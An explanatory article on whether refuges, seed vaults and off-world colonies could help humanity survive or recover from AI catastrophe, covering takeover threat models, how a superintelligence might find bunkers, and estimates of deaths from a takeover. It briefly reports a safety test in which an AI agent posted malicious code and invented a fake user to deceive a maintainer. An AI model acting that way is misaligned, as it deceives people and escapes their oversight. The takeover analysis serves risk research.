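# Refuges and civilizational recovery measures against AI catastrophe

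## What refuges, recovery measures and AI catastrophes are

A refuge is a place that can keep a group of people alive through a global catastrophe and let them help rebuild afterwards. A recovery measure is a preparation that helps survivors rebuild, such as a food plan, a seed bank, a store of tools or a library of practical knowledge. Both are meant for disasters that people fail to prevent. Older writing on them is mostly about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. Some AI researchers now think that AI could kill most or all people, or take power away from them. This raises the harder question of whether a refuge or a seed bank would protect anyone from an AI far more capable than humans, or only from the lesser disasters that AI might cause or worsen.

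### Refuges and recovery measures

The standard proposal, described in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015), is a well-stocked shelter occupied at all times by people trained to rebuild civilization. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists isolation and self-sufficiency among the qualities a successful refuge needs. Isolation keeps out the pathogen or the fighting, and self-sufficiency lets the inhabitants stay inside after deliveries stop.

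*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) proposes using military submarines, or vessels derived from them, to save a small part of humanity. A nuclear submarine can supply its crew with energy, oxygen, fresh water and perhaps food for years without help from the surface, and it can withstand a nearby nuclear explosion.

Beckstead points out that submarine crews, people in government and private disaster shelters, and peoples who prefer to stay isolated already serve the purpose of a refuge to some extent. The value of a new refuge is therefore only what it adds to these.

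The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is a recovery measure. It lies 120 metres inside a mountain on an Arctic island, has room for 2.5 billion seeds, and keeps them at −18 °C so that the world's crops outlast a disaster. The vault doesn't keep people alive, so it helps only if there are survivors who know about it and can get there. Refuges and recovery measures can overlap, since a refuge with tools, seeds and trained staff is both.

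### Collapse, extinction, takeover and disempowerment

Collapse is the loss of the population, industry and institutions that modern civilization needs, with some people still alive. A nuclear war that destroyed most cities and left scattered farming communities would cause a collapse. Extinction is the death of every human. An asteroid could cause extinction by throwing up so much dust that nobody could grow food for many years.

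Collapse can also lead to extinction slowly. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe a scenario in which the survivors of a nuclear war never recover and are eventually killed by a later catastrophe that an advanced civilization could easily have avoided. They regard the likelihood of survivors never recovering as an open and important question.

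Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the claim that AI could cause human extinction needs its own argument. Evidence that AI could do enormous harm is not enough to show that it could kill everyone, because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances and some may adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. They also set a fairly modest standard for recovery, which requires enough capacity for a viable human future but not today's institutions or technology.

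A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Small cases have already occurred. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that in a 2026 safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's AI model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task. It then invented a user to help persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

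That is very far from an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes a lecture in which Paul Christiano, the researcher behind a standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, defines the term. After a takeover, he says, AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who wants to stop them is as ineffective as a single person trying to stop the US military. People usually imagine a takeover by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every domain.

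Disempowerment means that humans are alive but have no meaningful influence over the future. Any takeover that spares people disempowers them. Disempowerment could also happen without a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual version in which people delegate more and more to AI and come to depend on it. Governments, courts and banks might, for example, hand over one kind of decision after another until nobody has a workable way to take them back. Everyone might be prosperous while this happened. A bunker would not help, because there would be no moment when anyone needed to enter it.

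### Why the question is live in late 2026

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

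Two months earlier, in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written in a post that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He considers the risk from current models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

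These are personal judgements by people close to the technology, and they concern different events. Hubinger's number is for extinction and Christiano's is for takeover. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly after. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes a September statement in which he wrote that "most people could die". If refuges can help in a takeover, it would have to be by keeping some people alive when most others die.

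### Four kinds of AI catastrophe

The events called "AI catastrophe" have little in common for people in a shelter. The most important difference to them is whether anything hostile is still in charge when they leave.

In **a completed takeover by a superintelligence**, a misaligned AI gains permanent control, and survivors share the planet with something much more capable than they are.

In a **failed or partial takeover**, AIs try to seize power, but people stop them or the AIs gain control of only some regions or systems. The fighting could do terrible damage, but humans keep or regain control of enough of the world to rebuild.

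Some AI catastrophes are **human-made disasters that AI assists**. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to help engineer a virus, or an AI system might feed false information to a government in a crisis and lead it into nuclear war. Such misuse doesn't require misalignment, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the AI may be working exactly as its makers intended. Once the virus is out, survivors face the same problem they would if people had made it without AI.

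**Loss of infrastructure.** An AI could attack power grids and communications. AI systems could also fail, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions all depend on the same few models, their failures may happen at the same time. Or people could do the damage themselves to stop an AI, for example by shutting down the electricity and networks that both it and everyone else depend on.

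The last three of these can all cause a lesser AI-driven collapse, meaning a civilization-scale disaster that leaves no AI in control of the world. Such a collapse could still kill a large part of humanity.

People in a sealed shelter can also find it hard to tell which kind of catastrophe is happening outside. If a superintelligence used a pandemic as a weapon, they could have no way to distinguish it from a terrorist's pandemic for the first few weeks. They would learn the difference later, depending on whether anything came looking for them.

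### Prevention, response and resilience

Refuges are one part of a larger set of defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the road to extinction into stages by asking how a catastrophe starts, why people don't stop it, and how it gets everyone. A layer of defence goes with each question:

- **Prevention** lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens at all. For AI takeover, this includes research on giving AIs the goals that their developers intend.
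- **Response** lowers the chance that a catastrophe grows into a severe global one. Shutting down a dangerous system before it spreads would be a response.
- **Resilience** lowers the chance that a severe global catastrophe ends in extinction. Refuges and recovery measures belong here.

The resilience layer exists to some degree without any planning. Some people spend months out of contact with everyone else, and some have several years of stored food. A catastrophe that kills most of humanity may leave a few people who can rebuild.

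To cause extinction, a risk has to get through all three layers, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write its probability as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global once it has begun, and e is the chance that it causes extinction once it is global. Halving any one of the three halves p. They therefore advise asking which factor the available money could halve the most times. A factor close to 1 is usually a poor target. Their example is a large asteroid. Once it hits, the catastrophe is almost certain to be global, so g is close to 1 and there is little point in spending on response. The money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards. When every layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk, spending on each has diminishing returns, so a large budget is best spread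 across all three.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If a hostile superintelligence would almost certainly find and kill everyone, e is close to 1 for that catastrophe, and money for refuges would be better spent on prevention. For an AI-assisted pandemic, e could be much lower and easier to reduce.

The value of e depends on how a catastrophe reaches the last survivors, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish five ways. A *ubiquity* risk, such as a deadly gamma-ray burst, is everywhere that people could be. A *vector* risk, such as a disease, travels with people. A *habitat* risk ruins the environment that people live in. A *capability* risk removes an ability that a society needs in the long run, and the collapse of civilization is an important case. An *agency* risk comes from a person or other agent deliberately trying to reach everyone. Their example of an AI catastrophe, in which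 an AI wipes out humanity so that nobody can interfere with its goals, is an agency risk. They observe that a deliberate actor may be able to anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them.

The paper supports shelters most clearly as a defence against vector and habitat risks, but it also suggests that continuously staffed underground refuges might add some resilience against agency risks.

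The table below applies these classes to the four kinds of AI catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the hostile AI, the engineered pandemic and the nuclear war, and the other entries extend their scheme.

| Kind of AI catastrophe | How it reaches the last survivors | What a refuge would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Completed takeover by a superintelligence | Agency | Stay hidden from, or be of no interest to, an opponent that can plan against it, with no end date |
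| Failed or partial takeover | Agency while the fighting lasts, then habitat or capability | Hold out until people are back in control |
| Human-made disaster that AI assists | Vector for a pandemic; habitat or capability for nuclear war | Keep the pathogen out, or feed people through years of failed harvests |
| Loss of infrastructure | Capability | Keep people fed without a power grid, and keep skills and tools in use |

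### The formula P × ΔR × V

The product c × g × e describes one risk at a time, and extinction is the only outcome it measures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say openly that they leave aside how to divide money between different risks. Judging a refuge against AI catastrophe requires adding up its effects over all four kinds, and it also requires some view of what a recovery would be worth. A simple formula does both:

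**Long-term gain from a measure = the sum, over kinds of catastrophe, of P × ΔR × V**

**P** is the chance that a catastrophe of a given kind happens within a stated period. It corresponds roughly to c × g, the chance that a risk gets past prevention and response.

**ΔR** ("delta R") is how much the measure raises R, the chance that humanity recovers once the catastrophe has happened. This term is easy to overestimate. If islanders or submarine crews would have rebuilt civilization anyway, a new bunker adds little to R even if everyone inside it lives. Survival alone also doesn't count as recovery, as when a hundred people live out their lives underground while an AI runs the planet.

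**V** is the value of the recovered civilization's whole future compared with extinction, which counts as zero. The case for refuges depends mostly on this term. Beckstead judged their expected cost per life saved unimpressive, since they hold so few people, but thought their cost per future generation allowed to exist could conceivably be impressive. How much weight the second figure deserves depends on how one values people who do not exist yet. Philosophers disagree about how large V is and even whether it is positive. V can also differ between kinds of catastrophe, because a society that rebuilds after a pandemic may not resemble one that rebuilds after a war with machines.

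Because the three terms are multiplied, the product is small if any one of them is close to zero. The warnings from Christiano and Hubinger are mostly about P for a completed takeover. Even if they are right, refuges may be a waste of money against that catastrophe if ΔR is close to zero there. The same refuge could be worth the money against a less likely pandemic in which it would change the outcome.

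The formula includes only the value of the long-term future that the people saved by a refuge make possible, not the value of their own lives. It also treats P as fixed, although a shelter that made its owner more willing to take risks would raise P.

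## Theoretical arguments about hiding from a superintelligence

No refuge has been tested against a superintelligence, so any value of ΔR for a completed takeover has to come from argument. That argument starts from a small literature, mostly about other disasters.

### The general case for refuges

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that even a very unlikely extinction event could be worth preventing, because extinction would prevent all future human lives. In a passage quoted by Beckstead, Matheny suggested building refuges on Earth, which might provide the same benefit as refuges in space for less money. Governments had bunkers for their leaders and vaults for seeds, but Matheny knew of no remote, self-sufficient refuge that was permanently occupied. Such a refuge wouldn't have to be large, since fewer than 100 people founded the populations of the Americas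 and of Polynesia. A group that size would need thousands of years to repopulate the planet, but Matheny considered this a minor drawback compared with extinction.

The economist Robin Hanson supplied the mathematics. As Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, points out, the sizes of many kinds of disaster seem to follow a power law:

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

The left side is the chance that, within a given period, a disaster strikes with a severity S (such as the number of deaths) above some level s. The constant k sets how common such disasters are overall, and α sets how quickly they become rarer as severity increases. When α is 1, disasters twice as large are half as common, so large and small ones do equal harm in total. When α is below 1, the largest do most of the harm. Hanson cites an α of 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks but 0.41 for deaths in wars.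 At 0.41, a war that kills ten times as many people is only about 2.6 times rarer. If that pattern holds for even the largest wars, most expected deaths from war come from wars that kill a large part of humanity.

The data contain no disaster that killed nearly everyone, so Hanson has to guess how the curve behaves there, and offers two guesses. Write T for the world's population and D for the number killed. With a hard cutoff, D is simply S until it reaches T, and then everyone is dead:

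D = min(S, T)

(The 2007 draft prints "max", evidently a slip, since no disaster can kill more people than there are.) With a soft cutoff, some people are much harder to kill than others, because they live far away or have stockpiles, good health or weapons:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Here a disaster with S equal to T kills half the population, and one with S equal to 99T still leaves 1% alive.

Hanson then assumes that humanity survives if at least 100 people remain close together. With the figures for war, the hard cutoff gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone. The soft cutoff gives a 1 in 500,000 chance of ending up with fewer than 100 people, and less than 1 in 3 million of ending up with none. If a few dozen people were left alive, a refuge could determine whether humanity survives. Halving the number of survivors needed would have the same effect as making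 these disasters about 25% rarer.

Refuges are useful only under the soft cutoff, where the chance of extinction is already low, at 1 in 500,000 a year or about 1 in 5,000 a century. Under the hard cutoff, extinction is 500 times more likely, but almost no disaster stops just short of killing everyone, and Hanson sees little point in preparing for one that does. These numbers illustrate a model and aren't forecasts, but they show that the case for a refuge depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive, as well as on how bad the disaster is.

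Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argues for refuges without using probabilities, because the paper is concerned with extinction events that nobody has foreseen and whose odds nobody can calculate. Engineers respond to a similar problem with safety margins and multiple barriers. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, they may limit it to 50 or even 10. A castle had a moat, then walls, then boiling oil, each meant to be enough on its own.

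Jebari's proposed barrier is an underground refuge for about 150 people, with decades of provisions, hydroponic crops, fish tanks and a small nuclear reactor. It would be continuously occupied, because latecomers might carry a disease that hadn't yet caused symptoms. Crews would rotate every year or so, and residents would be drafted, much like jurors. The doors would seal from inside, and the location would be a state secret. Jebari compares the cost to that of an Ohio-class submarine, about $2 billion, and notes that even ten times as much would be a fraction of the price of a Moon colony.

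### Beckstead's conditions and categories

Beckstead asked which disasters would actually give such a place something to do. Building a refuge is a bet that three things will all happen:

1. A global catastrophe occurs.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They then have advantages that let them help civilization recover when people outside could not have managed it alone.

In the formula P × ΔR × V, condition 1 is P, and conditions 2 and 3 together make up ΔR. Beckstead sorts a long list of proposed catastrophes by whether conditions 2 and 3 could plausibly hold, leaving aside the probability of each catastrophe.

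| Category | Main examples | What a refuge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanotechnology, physics accidents | Very little, because the people inside die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing essential, because enough people survive outside |
| Very long-term environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | Little, because the damage is still there when people come out |
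| Sole survivors of intense destruction | Possibly an engineered pandemic or a cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon built for long-lasting fallout) | A great deal, if everyone else really died |
| Global food crisis | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | A hidden food store that nobody can loot or share out |
| Social collapse | An unprecedentedly bad pandemic or war | A coordinated group with food, tools and skills in one place |

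The underkill row is partly an answer to Hanson, whose list of potentially civilization-ending disasters included earthquakes. Rock breaks under enough pressure, which seems to limit earthquakes to a magnitude not much above 9.6. An earthquake of about that size hit Chile in 1960 and was far from a global catastrophe. The power law for earthquakes must therefore stop holding well below the sizes that could end civilization, and Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of hurricanes. Hanson had conceded that the measured exponents hold only over the range of the data. The objection does not apply to wars and plagues, which have no comparable physical limit.

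Refuge advocates had placed much of their hope in scenarios where only people in refuges survive, but Beckstead thinks almost no disasters fit. Such a disaster would also have to kill the more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples and everyone else in remote places. Refuges are more promising for food crises and social collapse, though their advantage is small. A well-armed group that seized a grain elevator might survive a famine just as well as people in a refuge. Beckstead expects more than 1 person in 10,000 to survive a social collapse, which today would be over 800,000 people. A refuge would add almost nothing to their numbers or supplies, but it could provide organization if the other survivors were too scattered to work together.

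*Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery*, a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached much the same view, that it is hard to think of threats that would kill everyone except a few people in a bunker.

Beckstead's list omits slow political and cultural changes, such as the rise of a totalitarian regime, because refuges could do little about them. Gradual disempowerment by AI would belong in the same category.

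### Why a superintelligence is worse than a passive hazard

Beckstead discusses runaway AI only briefly in the paper. He groups it with alien invasion as a very powerful hostile force, and writes that such forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He offers little further argument, and this isn't enough to show that a refuge would fail. People are vastly more capable than rats but have failed for centuries to get rid of them. Unless it killed them by accident, an opponent that could easily kill the people in a refuge would still need to find them, reach them, and have a reason to do so.

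A superintelligence trying to find survivors would be an opponent, unlike hazards such as asteroid dust or a virus. Asteroid dust drifts with the wind and eventually settles, and a closed door with a good filter stops a virus that spreads through contact. People planning for such hazards need to get the design right only once. A superintelligence could undermine several things that refuges rely on, because it could search for survivors, adapt when a method fails, and wait as long as necessary.

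Hanson's soft cutoff depends on some people being much harder to kill than others. Distance, stockpiles and thick walls make a large difference against a plague, but much less against an opponent that can identify each advantage and work around it. If that opponent is determined to kill everyone, the result looks like Hanson's hard cutoff, with almost no chance that the killing stops when a hundred people are left.

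**Detection.** A refuge gives off heat. Jebari's refuge would have to grow food under lamps, and a person eats about 100 watts of food energy. If lamps and crops together turn 1 or 2% of the electricity into food, each resident needs 5 to 10 kilowatts, and 150 residents need roughly a megawatt. All of this becomes heat that has to leave the refuge. A megawatt coming out of one vent in an empty region would be conspicuous. If the heat were spread over a square kilometre of ground, it would amount to one watt per square metre, less than 1% of what sunlight supplies, and be much harder to detect. A careful designer could therefore hide much of the heat, at least from today's satellites.

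Building a refuge would leave records that are hard to hide, since someone has to order the reactor, enriched uranium, lamps and air filters and hire people to dig the hole. Jebari's yearly rotation of residents would also spread knowledge of the refuge. After ten years, about 1,500 former residents would know about it, as would the people who drafted, screened and quarantined them. The location therefore seems unlikely to stay a state secret. Even if it did, an AI that had taken over would presumably have access to the state's secrets, including records from years before anyone thought of hiding from it.

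In one well-known case, a journalist in 1992 exposed a secret shelter that the US government had built for Congress under the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia. Beckstead takes this as a hint that other bunkers may still be secret, which is fair, since well-hidden bunkers would not appear in public sources. But the journalist was one person without free access to government files, and a superintelligence might be able to find bunkers that a journalist could not.

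A refuge's walls offer little protection once an AI has located it. Jebari's sealed doors are meant to keep out looters and infected strangers, but an attacker with machines and time could block the air intake or the heat outlet without touching the door. An AI that controlled the world's industry could do this with a trivial share of its resources, so nearly all of the refuge's protection has to come from not being found or not being worth the trouble.

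Jebari's refuge has provisions for a few decades, and the reactor design he mentions runs for 30 years without refuelling. A hostile AI would have no such deadline. If it had a 1% chance of finding a given refuge each year, the refuge would have a 37% chance of staying hidden for a century (0.99 to the power of 100) and less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for five centuries. The yearly chance might fall if the AI searched thoroughly once and gave up, or rise as its sensors improved.

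More refuges would help only if they failed independently. Jebari requires safety barriers to be independent, so that whatever breaches one doesn't breach the next. A thinking opponent undermines that independence because it can use the method that uncovered one refuge on the others, and one captured list of suppliers might reveal several. The castle in Jebari's example also faced thinking enemies, but they were no cleverer than the defenders and couldn't stay indefinitely.

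Even if a refuge could hide perfectly from an AI that still controls the planet, it is hard to see how it could rebuild civilization while staying hidden. Survivors must eventually come out, farm, have children and build things, all of which would be visible from above. Hanson thought it could take a hundred people up to twenty thousand years to regain today's population and productivity.

### Death by industrial growth

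An AI might kill everyone in a refuge without knowing or caring that they were there. AISafety.info, a volunteer-run project that answers questions about AI risk, argues this in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*. It grants that remote populations might survive an AI-directed nuclear or biological attack and that the AI might then leave them alone. But it argues that a superintelligence with uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially and make the Earth uninhabitable by covering its surface with factories and power plants, capturing all of the sun's energy, or taking the planets apart for raw materials.

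Some rough arithmetic shows how little growth this takes. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Thirteen doublings of energy use would more than match that. A planet's radiating temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed, so doubling the total would warm the Earth by about 48 °C. World output has doubled about every fifteen years in the industrial era, by Hanson's reckoning, and at that pace thirteen doublings take almost two centuries. If an AI's industry doubled every year, they would take thirteen years. (The sum assumes fusion or sunlight collected in space. Solar panels on the ground mostly catch energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.)

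A deep bunker would not protect people from this even if the AI never looked for it, because the rock around it would slowly warm to match the surface and there would be no habitable surface to return to. In Beckstead's scheme, a takeover of this kind would also count as very long-term environmental damage.

To argue that such growth is likely, the AISafety.info answer relies on the claim that most possible arrangements of atoms contain no humans. The claim is true, but training doesn't pick an AI's goals at random from those arrangements. An AI might want something limited, or might put a small value on leaving people a place to live. AISafety.info itself counts an AI that cares "just a little bit about us" among the ways people could survive. So the argument is strong for an AI with open-ended ambitions and no concern for humans, but it gives little evidence of how probable such an AI is.

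### When a refuge might still help

One hope is that an AI would have no reason to hunt harmless people. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, a forum post, sorts hostile AIs by whether they would want to kill nobody in particular, selected people, a large group such as one country's citizens, or everyone. The post argues that humans threaten a superintelligence only briefly, until it has copied itself widely and stopped anyone from building a rival. After that, it may ignore them, as a god would ignore ants. A commenter replied that being harmless isn't enough, since people kill a great many ants. To be safe, people would have to be useful to the AI, or killing them would have to take more resources than they use.

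Harmlessness would save survivors only if the AI keeps its industry from ruining the climate, the AI sees no gain in a precautionary attack, and the survivors stay harmless. AISafety.info also says that remote people pose no threat as long as they don't start to rebuild civilization. This last condition is a serious problem for the case for refuges, because their purpose is rebuilding. An AI that spares harmless people would also be more likely to spare a fishing village than a secret bunker with a reactor and engineers, so building the bunker might lower its residents' chances of survival.

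A refuge is more likely to work while the AI is not yet dominant. During a failed or partial takeover, the AI would still be fighting human opponents, and sending drones after a bunker would leave fewer to use against them. A few hundred people underground would be a low priority. If the AI released a pathogen to disable its opponents, filtered air could save the people inside, and the refuge might even serve as a base for helping to retake control. All this depends on people winning before the food runs out, and Beckstead notes that existing government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's supply. The refuge must also provide something the winners lack. If people do win, the disaster becomes a food crisis or a social collapse, the two categories in which Beckstead found some use for refuges.

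Jebari's argument about unforeseen disasters is harder to assess. Beckstead replies that refuges are unsuited to every known scenario of intense destruction, because the event kills too many people, or too few, or does its damage through famine and social breakdown. These reasons look general, so on this view an unknown disaster would probably fit the same pattern. That is a reasonable default, though the disasters people have already thought of are weak evidence about the ones they haven't. In any case, a hostile superintelligence is no longer an unforeseen disaster.

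An AI might kill most people and then unexpectedly break down, or it might abandon Earth for somewhere with more energy. The forum post describes a scenario in which an AI that is dismantling the planet eventually stops, and people who hid well enough inherit whatever is left. For a refuge to help, the AI has to stop before the stores run out and before the surface becomes uninhabitable, and it must not leave other machines behind to carry on. The odds are not zero, but nobody has a good way to estimate them. After a completed takeover, hiding may lead to recovery only if the AI stops or leaves.

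### Mars and the Moon

Distance might not protect people from a superintelligence, even on Mars. Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, has long promoted settling Mars partly as a refuge. In 2012 he told Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, that a colony there would offer an escape from overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy humanity there too. According to Gizmodo Australia's retelling of a New York Times account, this hadn't occurred to Musk, who was allegedly left speechless and soon afterwards invested in DeepMind.

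Accounts differ on when Musk accepted that Earth's dangers would also threaten Mars. The investor Peter Thiel, quoted in UnHerd (2025), dates the change to 2024, but Musk wrote on X in July 2026 that he had always known it. According to Basenor's *Musk on Mars*, he now defends Mars as a refuge by arguing that the journey takes six months and ships can leave only once every 26 months, so anything that goes wrong on Earth would have trouble getting there.

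A Mars colony's isolation is good protection against pandemics, because six months in a spacecraft is a very long quarantine. It is much weaker protection against an AI, because software can travel by radio, which reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. If the colony stayed in contact with Earth, an AI could attack the computers that run its air and water. Without contact, the colony would have to be fully self-sufficient on a planet where a failed air supply kills everyone. An AI that did need to send hardware would have no deadline, so it could easily wait the 26 months between launch windows.

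A Mars colony would also be impossible to hide, because everyone on Earth would know where it was and its heat would stand out on a cold, empty planet. A disused mine would be harder to detect. The colony might last longer if the AI had no interest in people and was only using up the Earth for materials, and the forum post recommends Mars for that case. But such an AI could later do the same to Mars.

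A refuge beyond Earth may also be built too late. In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, which it could build in less than ten years, whereas Mars would take more than twenty (post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026)). Both timelines run well past the three years in which Christiano sees a high risk of takeover. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Pivots to the Moon* (2026) describes the Moon as a faster "backup", but the Apollo crews got there in about three days and a radio signal takes little more than a second, so the move gives up most of the distance on which Musk's defence of Mars relies.

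The cost is also high. Jebari scaled up an estimate for a four-person lunar base to 80 colonists and got about $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year to run it. This excludes the cost of the industry the colonists would need to be self-sufficient. He thought the true figure might be two or three times higher. Cheaper rockets would reduce these costs but would not affect the radio link.

Musk no longer seems to count on distance for safety. He told The Economist in July 2026 that Mars had only ever been a means of preserving human consciousness, and that AI would necessarily be part of any future plan (summarized in Advanced Television's *Musk*, 2026). In an interview released by Tablet magazine on 1 December, he said he hoped a superintelligent AI would watch over humanity (reported in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026). Survival would then depend on the AI's goals, wherever people lived.

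In the same interview, Musk proposed storing copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (Миронов, 2026) lists loss of control over AI among the threats Musk had in mind, along with natural disasters and a world war. An archive needs no air or food and threatens nobody, so it might well outlast a colony. But Musk also warned that the destruction of modern civilization could set technology back by centuries, and people set back that far would have no rockets to retrieve the archive.

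## Estimates of how many people would survive an AI takeover

People might also survive a takeover without hiding, if the AI let them live. The most detailed estimate is in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. If misaligned AIs take over, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that every human dies, and he expects about 50% of people now living to die, averaged over outcomes that range from almost nobody dying to everybody dying.

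His definitions affect both numbers. He doesn't count it as a takeover if the AIs get their power through deals with humans that the AIs mostly honour. He counts it as extinction if the takeover leads to every human dying within 300 years. A person counts as dead if the AI turns them into a very different person against their will. If the AI scans someone's brain and runs it as software (an "upload"), that person counts as alive if they would accept this on reflection.

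### The cost of sparing people

Greenblatt accepts that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. But he thinks even a very weak reason could be enough, because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources.

Keeping people alive would hinder the AI mainly by delaying it. The AI would have to move people into shelters before its industry overheated the planet, or do more of its building in space. Greenblatt thinks this would probably slow the AI down by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Delay matters to an ambitious AI because the universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach.

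A month's delay would reduce the volume of space the AI could reach by roughly one part in 64 billion. A spacecraft leaving now at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are today about 16 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16 billion each year. The monthly loss fits Greenblatt's figure of well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.

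Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in a 2023 comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that killing people would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

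Greenblatt lists three situations in which a tiny motive would not save people:

- The AI is impatient, so that a month's delay costs it far more than a millionth of what it wants. He adds that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from a takeover and would be more willing to make deals with humans.
- Several AIs are racing one another to expand, and any that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of the resources.
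- The AI cares slightly but never gets around to acting on it. Human organisations almost never do a good job on priorities this small.

A tiny motive to keep humans alive would also do little to protect people whose deaths would help the AI win, and it might not save the Earth. Keeping people alive in shelters takes fewer resources than keeping the planet habitable, so an AI that cared very slightly might boil the oceans and house the survivors indoors.

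One commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that an AI that cares slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. A billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans in it, other things being equal, and still choose the extra galaxy every time.

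Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a small fraction of what it has, however much that turns out to be. People often behave like this. Even fairly committed utilitarians, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to keep humans. So the fact that sparing humans would take few resources protects people only from AIs whose goals have a particular structure, and nobody knows how likely training is to produce that structure in a superintelligence.

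### Three causes of death

Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that the AI's industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive fails at about 20%. The chance that the motive exists and works is then 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. He raises this to about 75% because there is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

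An AI might actively want to kill people, or to remake them in ways that amount to killing them. Humans are prominent in the data that AIs learn from, so an AI could end up with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific ones. He estimates an 8% chance that such motives would cause many deaths and a 4% chance that they would cause extinction.

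Killing people might help an AI take over or stay in power. Greenblatt guesses that, if the AI's expansion doesn't cause extinction, it would kill 25% of people on average for these reasons, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The chances of extinction add up to 15% + 4% + (0.85 × 5%), or about 23%, close to his 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people who die to about 50%.

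The estimate of the share killed during the takeover itself is especially uncertain, and Greenblatt says the true figure could be a majority of people or almost nobody. He expects weaker AIs to kill more because they would find it harder to win otherwise. In the comments, he defends his fairly low average by comparing a takeover to human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's population. Critics reply that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI with enough robots wouldn't need one. This is a good reply, but an AI could still have other reasons for restraint, since mass killing provokes resistance and an AI that was steadily gaining power anyway could do better by waiting.

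### Whether an AI would care at all

The 85% depends heavily on Greenblatt's unusual view that an AI might spare humans because someone else would compensate it for doing so, such as aliens it expects to meet who care about species like ours. This could even happen through "acausal trade", in which parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. In a later comment, he put the chance that AIs care enough about people for their own reasons at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at about 75%, as long as they care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

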